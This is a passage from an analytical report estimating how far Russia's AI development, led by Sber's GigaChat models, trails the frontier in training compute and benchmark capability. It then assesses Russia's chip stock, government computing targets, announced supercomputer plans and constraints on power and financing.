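The gap can also be expressed in years by estimating when a frontier run first used 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At fivefold growth a year, a factor of 170 takes 3.2 years, so working back from Grok 4 points to the spring of 2022. Working back from GPT-4 gives January 2022. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, fits these dates well. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

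GigaChat 3 Ultra appeared in November 2025, so the delay was about three and a half to four years. Using growth rates of four and six times a year widens the range only slightly, to 3.2–4.1 years. Even without a trend line, the delay was at least two years and eight months, because GPT-4 came out that much earlier and used about seven times as much compute.

The delay grows by a month every month until a Russian developer does a larger training run. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra probably used about as much compute as its predecessor, so unless another run has been larger, the delay is now more than four and a half years. The compute used to train GigaChat 4, announced in late November 2026, is unknown. To keep the delay the same as a year earlier, Sber would have needed 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times as much as for GigaChat 3 Ultra. That is 50% more than the upper estimate of what a Russian cluster can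 do in 100 days.

### The delay in capability

Sber compared GigaChat 3.5 Ultra with DeepSeek V3.2 on 15 tests and published the results on GigaChat's model card in July 2026. The two models' average scores are almost equal, but their scores on individual tests differ more.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
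| Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| MATH 500 (competition mathematics) | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| MERA Text (Russian-language tasks) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| **Average of all 15 tests** | **46.2** | **60.1** | **61.0** |

Russian-language tests and head-to-head contests make up almost half of the list, and they help GigaChat. On the other eight tests, GigaChat averages 51.7 and DeepSeek averages 54.7.

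The contests, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-5, are particularly weak evidence. According to GigaChat's release note, the judge was the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra won 68.7 per cent of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 also won 68 per cent of its contests with GPT-5, although GPT-5 is stronger on a broad set of benchmarks. The judge may therefore have been rewarding style.

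DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, so Sber matched its average score about seven and a half months later. But V3.2 was itself behind the frontier. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek V3.2 at 146.5 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this index since September 2024.

A model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier one, so scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three dates an analyst can measure the lag from: the date of the next frontier model above it, the date of the next one below it, or the date when a fitted trend line crosses its score. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra scores 146.5 points. The model above it is OpenAI's o3 from 16 April 2025, the one below is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 31 March, and the trend line crosses its score in early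 May. These dates put GigaChat 3.5 Ultra 14 to 15½ months behind.

This is probably too generous to Sber. Sber's table compares GigaChat with the "instruct version" of V3.2, which answers without first reasoning at length, whereas Epoch's score probably reflects the stronger reasoning mode. The bug-fixing scores suggest the same. Epoch AI (2025) measured 52 per cent on SWE-bench Verified for the older DeepSeek V3.1, compared with the 44.8 per cent Sber reports for V3.2, though they used different software to run the test.

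Another Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, gives a rough idea of the size of the correction. Epoch rates the July 2025 reasoning version at 144.8 and the instruct version at 139.0. If the same 5.7-point difference applies to DeepSeek, Sber matched a level of about 140.7. The trend line passed that level in December 2024, 19 months before GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. The lag is 22 months if counted from the frontier model below that level.

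Sber describes GigaChat 3.5 Ultra as an "instant" model, and it looks much better when compared with other instant models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, scores 143.6, 15 points below the full GPT-5.5. A Russian user who wants quick answers may therefore notice little difference, but the leading companies' reasoning models are far stronger on harder work.

### Independent tests and the best models of 2026

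IT Brief UK noted that Sber's performance claims were based on internal tests. No outside laboratory appears to have published a full evaluation of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, and Epoch's index includes no Russian models.

The nearest thing to an outside check on Sber's results is MERA, a Russian leaderboard that belongs to an industry alliance Sber helped to found. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra ranked 22nd there with an overall score of 0.712. This matches the 71.2 in Sber's July table, so Sber at least reported its older model's result accurately. The weaker preview version was listed first on GigaChat's GitHub page, so either other models overtook it quickly or the claim covered only part of the ranking. On MERA's separate programming benchmark, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra scored 0.361 overall and 0.349 on the test of code in real projects. Sber says that version 3.5 is much better at programming, but nobody seems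 to have confirmed this independently.

In Epoch's data up to 1 September 2026, the top score was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June. That is 16 to 22 points above the level Sber matched, or roughly two to two and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Extending the trend line to early December gives 168.8, with a 90 per cent prediction interval of 165.2 to 175.0. By that standard, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra is now between 1.6 and 2 years behind.

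Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 their models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by more than 14 months. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3, in the same month that Sber released GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. So Sber had caught up with a Chinese model from the previous winter, but not with the best Chinese model available by then.

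### Why the compute gap is larger than the capability gap

Better algorithms explain much of the difference. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1-405B, which scores 129.0 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, scores 133.1, and its main training stage used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. A developer that starts later can use improved methods, so it needs less compute than the first developer did to reach the same level.

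Training models to reason has had a similar effect. Epoch's article on GPT-5 estimates that the new techniques let developers cut the main training run roughly tenfold without losing performance. OpenAI used them to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks, with less training compute. Sber also made progress in 2026 without larger runs. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 8.6 to 42.6 between versions 3.1 and 3.5, although the two models probably took similar amounts of compute. Sber also changed the architecture and data, so online reinforcement learning doesn't account for the whole gain.

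More training compute does not guarantee a better model. Grok 4 scores 146.9 on the index, almost the same as DeepSeek V3.2, whose base model used about 150 times less training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that some people suspect Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made.

Copying those improvements once they are published costs much less than finding them. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, five times Sber's entire AI budget for that year. Sber avoided some of this research cost by adapting DeepSeek's published design for GigaChat 3 Ultra. The saving depends on other developers continuing to publish, and a company that copies their work still has to wait for publication and then train its own model.

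Synthetic data could pass on even more of another developer's compute. If a stronger foreign model wrote some of the 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens in GigaChat 3's corpus, Sber benefited from a training run that does not appear in any Russian total. The size of any such contribution is unknown. Epoch's article raises the same problem for American models, where it discusses whether the compute used for a large model should count towards a smaller one that learns from its output.

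Some of the apparent closeness comes from old benchmarks on which scores can hardly rise. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a text, two GigaChat and two DeepSeek base models all score between 88.9 and 89.5 in Sber's table. On Terminal-Bench 2, which leaves much more room for improvement, DeepSeek's score is more than double GigaChat's. Gaps can also differ by subject. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch's general index since January 2026 (Epoch AI), but by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Russia is therefore probably further behind on long autonomous tasks than its average score suggests.

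The capability delay better indicates what Russian users can get today, while the compute figures better indicate what Russia could develop if foreign laboratories stopped publishing their methods and models.

### Vedyakhin's claim of parity with ChatGPT 5

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's first deputy chief executive, described a much smaller gap in a Reuters interview at the AI Journey conference in November 2025. He reportedly said that GigaChat 2 Max was comparable to ChatGPT 4.0 and that the new GigaChat Ultra Preview was on par with ChatGPT 5.0. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it mentions no test. The comparison appears in a longer version of the interview carried by The Kathmandu Post (2025) and ThePrint, but not in the short version, *New AI club will bestow nuclear-like power on the winners* (Bryanski, 2025).

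Sber's own results contradict the claim. On the 11 tests for which the GigaChat 3.1 Ultra card gives both scores, the preview averages 0.60 and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 averages 0.65. In head-to-head contests, the preview scored 43.6, below both DeepSeek (74.4) and Sber's older GigaChat 2 Max (59.1). Epoch rates that DeepSeek model at 137.1, which is 13 points below GPT-5, or about 11 months of frontier progress.

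Sber's July 2026 table allows a more direct comparison. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, an improved version of the preview, won only 38 per cent of its head-to-head comparisons with GPT-5 on each of two Russian-language sets. The preview may have come close to GPT-5 on some Russian tasks, since it slightly outscored the March DeepSeek model on MERA, but the claim of parity was wrong as a general statement.

Vedyakhin also said that the United States and China were six to nine months ahead of Russia and the other countries with their own models. That is hard to reconcile with parity with GPT-5, which was little more than three months old at the time. The estimate was reasonable for China alone, because Sber's next flagship matched the average of DeepSeek V3.2 after seven and a half months. The United States was about twice as far ahead as China.

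Vedyakhin was more pessimistic about hardware. According to Bryanski, he expected Russia to struggle to match the leaders in computing power, especially because of sanctions, and thought the gap was likely to grow. He added that excessive investment in AI infrastructure might never pay off, but that view suits Sber, which can't buy all the chips it wants. His admission about the computing gap did nothing to promote Sber's products, so it deserves more weight than the comparison with ChatGPT.

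By the summer of 2026 his tone had changed. "We are not playing catch-up," he told the Chinese publication GeekPark about Russia's exhibits at the WAIC 2026 conference, according to a-ai.ru. But he was promoting Russian AI to foreign customers, and spending figures support his earlier view. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twice what Sber planned to spend on AI in the whole year.

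### Is Russia trying to reach the frontier?

Samuel Bendett, an adviser to the Russia Studies Programme at the American research organisation CNA, agrees that hardware is the main problem. He says in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* that Russia has a strong pool of mathematicians and engineers, but that hardware "has always been the weakness", going back to the early Cold War. His examples are mostly military and include cheap single-board computers, so they suggest that Russia is behind in compute but don't show how far.

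Bendett also worries that internet restrictions delay Russian projects by cutting developers off from Western applications, databases and algorithms. This could matter a great deal for the capability gap, which would be larger if Russian developers couldn't borrow so much from abroad.

CSIS goes further, concluding that Russia is not competing in frontier AI. It notes that Russia's national AI strategy acknowledges limited access to advanced computing and concentrates on applying existing technology. The conclusion fits the compute figures, but CSIS overstates it by writing that Russia adapts foreign open-weight models "rather than developing large foundational models from scratch", since there is good evidence that Sber trained its recent flagship models from scratch. CSIS was studying drones and military AI, where adapting a finished model is usually the sensible choice.

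Vedyakhin's interview suggests why Sber still pays to train its own models. He said Russia needs at least two or three original models, not "retrained foreign models", for public services, healthcare and education, because nobody may upload confidential information to a foreign model. A domestic model can meet that need even if it is a year or two behind the best. Sber's large training runs are therefore compatible with CSIS's main finding.

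Clark was even more sceptical in June 2025. After looking at a small GigaChat model, he expected Russian developers to struggle to compete even among small open-weight models. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra's results suggest that this was somewhat harsh, at least for Sber's larger models, but they do not bring Russia near the frontier.

### If the estimate of Russia's chips is wrong by a factor of three

An error in the estimated stock would not change the 170-fold ratio, because GigaChat 3 Ultra's training compute is estimated from the model's size and the amount of training text, not from a chip count. It would change the estimate of what Russia could train next. In the table, the upper estimate of training capacity, 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, is assumed to scale in proportion to the stock. The table also shows an extreme case in which every accelerator in the country runs in one cluster at 40 per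 cent utilisation.

| | A third of the estimate | Central estimate | Three times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock (H100-equivalents) | 6,100 | 18,200 | 54,600 |
| Upper training capacity (FLOP) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 as a multiple of that capacity | 150 | 50 | 17 |
| December 2026 trend as a multiple | 1,400 | 480 | 160 |
| Whole stock in one cluster (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
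| Grok 4 as a multiple of the whole stock | 24 | 8 | 2.7 |

Even with three times as many chips in one place, Russia could not match Grok 4's training compute in 100 days. It would need about 146,000 H100s, which is eight times the central estimate of its stock and more than three times the upper end of the 90 per cent interval. Uncertainty about the frontier matters more than uncertainty about Russia's stock, since the low and high estimates for the largest training run of late 2026 differ almost tenfold.

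Frontier training compute triples about every eight months, so a threefold error in the estimate of Russia's largest possible training run would change the estimated delay of several years by only about eight months.

GigaChat's benchmark scores would also stay the same if Russia turned out to have more chips. It would only mean that Russian developers had used a smaller share of their hardware. A future model trained with three times as much compute might close some of the capability gap. The gain would be worth about eight months if compute alone drove progress at the frontier, but it would probably be smaller because better algorithms also contribute. Sber's flagship would still be behind the best American models.

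## What the government targets and announced projects would add

Russia's main official target for computing power is one exaflop by 2030. In the unit the government seems to have used, this would take 25,000 to 33,000 H100s, probably more than the whole country has today. If they all went into one cluster, Russia could do a training run about ten times as large as the largest it can probably manage now. Industry groups and companies have proposed bigger plans, but apparently none has produced a machine yet.

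### What one exaflop means

Early in 2024, Putin told the government to increase the power of Russia's supercomputers and define "specific parameters" for the increase, according to bne IntelliNews. On 15 February he amended the national AI strategy by Decree 124, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amendments to the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS's summary says the updated strategy calls for computing power to grow from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. The number of chips this requires depends almost entirely on the unit.

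| How the exaflop is measured | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 16-bit with sparsity | 500 |
| Dense 16-bit | 1,000 |
| 64-bit theoretical peak | 15,000 |
| 64-bit Linpack score | 25,000 to 33,000 |

The Linpack figures come from two Nebius machines outside Russia. The 2023 machine averaged 30.6 teraflops per H100, judging by its TOP500 entry. The second, installed in 2025, scored 202.4 petaflops. Its TOP500 entry lists 718,848 cores, which implies 624 servers with 4,992 H200s, or 40.5 teraflops per chip. Newer software and the H200's larger memory probably explain the higher figure.

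The government probably measured compute by Linpack performance, since its starting figure of 0.073 exaflops matches the combined Linpack score of Russia's seven TOP500 machines. All seven were still on the list in 2022, the base year for several of the strategy's other targets. Their combined theoretical peak is a much worse match, at about 0.1 exaflops if they all reached the same share of peak on Linpack as Chervonenkis.

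Yandex, Sber and MTS owned 97 per cent of the compute in that starting figure, so meeting the target depends mainly on what companies buy and only slightly on the state's scientific computers.

Linpack is also an awkward measure of progress in AI, because newer AI chips are barely faster at 64-bit arithmetic. The University of Florida's B200s averaged about 35 teraflops each on the test, so an exaflop would take almost 29,000 of them. It would take about as many H100s, but the B200s would provide around 66,000 H100-equivalents for AI. A buyer of the latest chips could therefore add a great deal of training capacity and still look far from the target.

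### Progress so far

Russia's combined TOP500 score, the measure behind the starting figure, has fallen slightly to 69 petaflops because two of the original seven machines have dropped off the list, leaving five.

The hardware in the country is probably much closer to the target. The central estimate includes about 15,700 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips imported since the invasion. If these ran at the speeds of the two Nebius machines, they would add 0.5 to 0.6 exaflops on Linpack and bring the national total to between 0.55 and 0.7. At the top of the estimate's 90 per cent interval, Russia would already have passed one exaflop. But many of these chips may be in cloud servers that were never part of a supercomputer, and a total based on published scores would not include them.

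The state's scientific machines have grown by much smaller amounts. www1.ru's *114.67 teraflops* (2024) describes an upgrade that doubled the peak speed of the Sergey Godunov supercomputer at the Sobolev Institute of Mathematics to 114.67 teraflops. Two H100s have a higher 64-bit peak than the upgraded machine, and an exaflop is about 8,700 times the machine's peak. HSE University raised its cluster's peak from 2.2 to 3.5 petaflops in December 2025, roughly what 20 H100s would add. The cluster ranks 10th in Russia's Top50 at that speed. The university expects to open a second supercomputer, mainly for AI, by the end of 2026.

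Larger state plans have so far produced only planning documents. In April 2025, Putin told the government to consider creating a national supercomputer centre and to report by 15 July, according to www1.ru's *National Supercomputer Center May Appear in Russia* (2025). In March 2026, the prime minister approved a roadmap that covers common requirements for supercomputer centres, rules for access to them, a research network and a programme for Russian software, according to www1.ru's *Mishustin approved a roadmap for supercomputers* (2026). These measures could help scientists use existing machines better, but they add no chips. The decree that requires private data centres to reserve a tenth of their capacity, which Stan describes, also only redistributes existing capacity.

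Funding is also uncertain. At a million dollars for an eight-chip server, an exaflop's worth of H100s would cost 3.1 to 4.1 billion dollars, or 235 to 310 billion roubles. The strategy again relies heavily on companies. According to CSIS, it calls for corporate investment in AI to rise from 123 billion to 850 billion roubles a year by 2030. If companies spent 16 per cent of the 850 billion on accelerators, the rough share estimated earlier for Sber, they could buy about 14,000 H100s a year and reach an exaflop in around two years.

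In 2026, however, the government was still working out who would pay. Business Magazine's *Russia to Unite State and Business Efforts for AI Development* reports that Putin told the government to devise a way to finance AI with money from the state, private business and state corporations. On 26 November, nearly three years after the exaflop target entered the strategy, he proposed a system of public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly, Kommersant reported.

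Officials could also declare the target met by changing the unit. Moscow State University already describes MSU-270 as having 400 "AI petaflops". By that measure, two and a half such machines would make an exaflop. MSU-270 would probably score less than 10 petaflops on Linpack, or under 1 per cent of the target.

### Ten supercomputers with H100s

In late 2023, the quasi-governmental organisation Digital Economy said Russia could build ten new supercomputers by 2030, with the H100 as the reference chip. bne IntelliNews describes them as having "a capacity of 10,000-15,000" GPUs and later refers to a total of 15,000. But Shilov, in *Russia Plans to Use Banned Nvidia H100 GPUs to Build Top 10*, reads the proposal as 10,000 to 15,000 chips in each machine, or 100,000 to 150,000 in total.

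The reported cost of $6 billion supports Shilov's reading. For 100,000 to 150,000 chips, that is $40,000 to $60,000 per chip, a normal price once servers and networks are included. For 15,000 chips in total, it would be $400,000 per chip. A Selectel manager quoted by bne IntelliNews also spoke of a single cluster with 15,000 H100s, which he said would be among the most powerful in the world.

Shilov expected one such system to deliver "450 FP64 TFLOPS" and called this half an exaflop. He must have meant petaflops, which would be 30 to 45 teraflops per chip, close to the Nebius results. Two or three of the ten proposed machines would therefore be enough to meet the target the government set a few months later.

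Digital Economy said only that Russia could build the machines, and its spokesman said it was still collecting ideas from business. Three years later, there is no sign that anyone has funded the machines or started building them. Maxim Koposov, who runs the Russian technology firm Promobit and supplied the cost estimate, doubted at the time that anyone could import so many chips without the manufacturer noticing.

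### The forecast of 70,000 chips and Sber's 500 billion roubles

Managers at Rostelecom and MTS forecast that Russia will need 70,000 GPUs by 2030, but neither company promised to buy them. According to www1.ru, 70,000 would be a sevenfold increase on the 10,000 then in Russian data centres. If Russia already had almost 19,000 accelerators at the time, as the central estimate suggests, the increase would be less than fourfold.

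The forecast does not specify which GPUs Russia needs either. If all 70,000 were H100s, they would provide almost four times the AI computing speed of Russia's present stock. If they were all A100s, which www1.ru names alongside the H100 as the most popular choice, they would equal about 22,000 H100-equivalents, only a fifth more than the central estimate of the present stock.

*Supercomputer for 500 Billion Rubles to Appear in Russia*, from www1.ru, describes a more concrete plan. It relays a report in the newspaper Vedomosti that Sber may spend at least 500 billion rubles on a new supercomputer for AI and science. The sources, people close to the bank and in the IT industry, described thousands of computing nodes but did not give the number of chips.

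If 70 per cent of the money went on accelerator servers and the rest on buildings, power and cooling, 500 billion roubles would buy about 37,000 H100s at a million dollars per server, or 74,000 at the earlier price of half a million. This assumes 76 roubles to the dollar. Either purchase would at least triple Russia's present stock. The sum is plausible for Sber because it is less than one and a half times the bank's planned AI spending for 2026. But Sber has apparently not confirmed the plan, and it could also count its regular AI spending towards the total.

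### Why AI data centres supposedly need two gigawatts

Russia's Energy Ministry expects AI data centres to need 2 to 2.5 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, far more than the chips in any of the plans would use. The newer Nebius machine draws 5.3 megawatts for its 4,992 H200s, or about 1.06 kilowatts per chip. Adding 30 per cent for cooling and other losses gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 70,000 chips would need about 0.1 gigawatts. At the same rate, 2 to 2.5 gigawatts would power 1.4 to 1.8 million chips.

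Newer hardware can't explain the difference. Even if each chip drew twice as much power, 70,000 of them would need only 0.2 gigawatts.

The most likely explanation is that the ministry's figure covers all kinds of data centres. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak wrote in June 2026 that Russian data centres had a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts and would reach 4.3 gigawatts by 2030, according to TASS. The expected growth for all computing is therefore 2.5 gigawatts, the same as the upper figure for AI alone. Novak also wrote that the largest investors, such as Sber, Yandex, Rostelecom and Rosatom, would together need about 2 gigawatts. These companies run banking systems, search engines, storage and government services as well as AI.

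The forecast also comes from the companies that want the electricity. According to www1.ru, deputy energy minister Petr Konyushenko described it as the prospects that "the players voiced" in a working group on power supply. A company that may wait more than a year for a grid connection has good reason to request more power than it expects to use, particularly if asking costs little. Data centres also need spare capacity for breakdowns and later expansion.

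Novak's figure of 1.8 gigawatts is therefore almost useless for estimating how many AI chips Russia has. If accelerators used all of that power, Russia would have about 1.3 million H100s, some 70 times the central estimate. The actual stock probably needs around 30 megawatts, including cooling, which is less than 2 per cent of the total, so the number of AI chips could double without visibly changing the total. Novak's figure covers data centres for "useful computations", which presumably excludes cryptocurrency mining, and a total that included mining would be even less informative.

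He forecast that data centres' electricity use would grow by 18 per cent a year, which doesn't imply an AI boom either. At that rate, 1.8 gigawatts would become 4.1 gigawatts in five years.

### What full delivery would change

The table assumes that each plan is delivered in full, with H100s in one cluster. The last column uses the earlier assumptions of 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Adding the rows together would double-count some chips, because a new Sber supercomputer would also count towards the exaflop and 70,000-chip plans.

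| Plan | H100s | Power with cooling (megawatts) | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exaflop on Linpack | 25,000 to 33,000 | 35 to 46 | 0.9 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| One of the ten proposed supercomputers | 10,000 to 15,000 | 14 to 21 | 3.4 to 5.1 × 10^25 |
| All ten supercomputers | 100,000 to 150,000 | 140 to 210 | 3.4 to 5.1 × 10^26 |
| Industry forecast, if all H100s | 70,000 | 100 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
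| Sber's 500 billion roubles | 37,000 to 74,000 | 50 to 100 | 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^26 |

A Russian training run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2030 would be about 30 times the size of the one for GigaChat 3 Ultra, but it would trail American developers by almost six years, compared with about four and a half years now. They had passed that level by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Matching the largest known run of 2025 would require all ten supercomputers joined together.

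How owners divide the chips among clusters matters as much as the total. Five clusters the size of Nebius's newer machine would also reach an exaflop, but each could do only 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less than twice the upper estimate of what Russia can do now.

A single one-exaflop machine would make Russia look much stronger in the TOP500. In June 2026, the American machine Aurora held fourth place with 1,012 petaflops, according to Egorshev. A machine that fast would rank lower by 2030, at about 16th if machines near the top of the list slipped at the pace Chervonenkis has since 2021. The three American machines in the top four already have a combined score of 4.2 exaflops, four times Russia's national target.

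*China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports a goal of 9,800 exaflops by 2030, up from 2,185 in June 2026. The article does not give the precision, but these can't be Linpack figures, since the world's fastest computer, which is Chinese, scores only 2.2 exaflops. If China counts dense 16-bit speed, its target is equivalent to about 10 million H100s. That would be 300 to 400 times the Russian target when both are converted into chips, although the published figures differ by a factor of 9,800.

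### Chips, loans and construction

The supply of chips is probably the biggest obstacle. Adding an exaflop with new H100s would require 3,100 to 4,100 servers. At Shreya's 2024 shipping rate, they would arrive in 14 to 18 months. At 300 servers a year, in line with the earlier judgement of "a few hundred" for 2026, they would take 10 to 14 years. Russia could reach the target sooner if many of its existing chips count towards it or new suppliers appear. Sber is interested in Chinese accelerators, which could add AI capacity but would help meet a Linpack target only if they were fast at 64-bit arithmetic.

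Russian-made accelerators are very unlikely to fill the gap by 2030. At its AI conference in November 2026, Sber showed a prototype processor that combines optical and electronic components. PlayGround.ru, a gaming news site, reports that it performs slightly over 1 trillion operations per second. An H100 performs 989 trillion at dense 16-bit precision, so the prototype is roughly a thousand times too slow to replace the chips Sber buys abroad.

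High interest rates have done more visible damage to construction. Xpert.Digital's *Putin's digital dead end* cites a study by the consultancy Tekhexpo and the research group PKR, which counted 38 Russian data-centre projects, worth 168.6 billion roubles, halted within three years. The number under active construction fell by 41.6 per cent, to 42, between May 2023 and May 2026. The central bank's key rate reached 21 per cent in October 2024 and was still 15 per cent in March 2026.

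Investment in the active projects fell by only 26.3 per cent, so the average surviving project was about a quarter larger in roubles. Inflation explains some of that, but smaller developers that depend on bank loans have probably suffered most. Novak still expects capacity to more than double by 2030, so Xpert.Digital goes too far in calling this a "collapse".

Higher interest rates raise the cost of financing buildings more than chips. If a company repays a loan in equal yearly instalments over 20 years, a rise in the rate from 7.5 to 21 per cent more than doubles each payment. Over five years, a typical life for a server, the same rise adds only 38 per cent to each payment. A company with room in an existing data centre can therefore still afford accelerators when a new building would be too expensive. Sber can also pay for much of its equipment without borrowing.

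Electricity is more of a local problem than a national one. About 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in Moscow and the surrounding region, according to Novak, and Xpert.Digital reports that investors there find it virtually impossible to get a new grid connection. But a cluster used only for training doesn't have to be near its users, so it could be built in Irkutsk, Krasnoyarsk or Khakassia, which are among the regions Novak considers promising.

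Putin's energy plans would supply far more power than the chip targets require. Nuclear Engineering International reported that at Sber's conference in November 2025 he linked AI to small nuclear plants, coal, hydropower and a programme of 38 new reactors over less than two decades. A one-exaflop cluster of H100s would use less than 5 per cent of the output of one 1,000-megawatt reactor. His newer proposal to connect data centres to existing power stations would be quicker than building new ones. Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund, said in November 2026 that buyers worldwide were waiting four to five years for gas turbines, according to RBC.

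The October drone strikes have made it riskier to put so many chips in one place. A single site with 30,000 H100s would contain more AI hardware than the whole country probably has now, and Ukraine would have a strong reason to attack it. Spreading the chips over several distant sites would limit the damage from one strike, but it would also lose most of the increase in the largest training run Russia could do.
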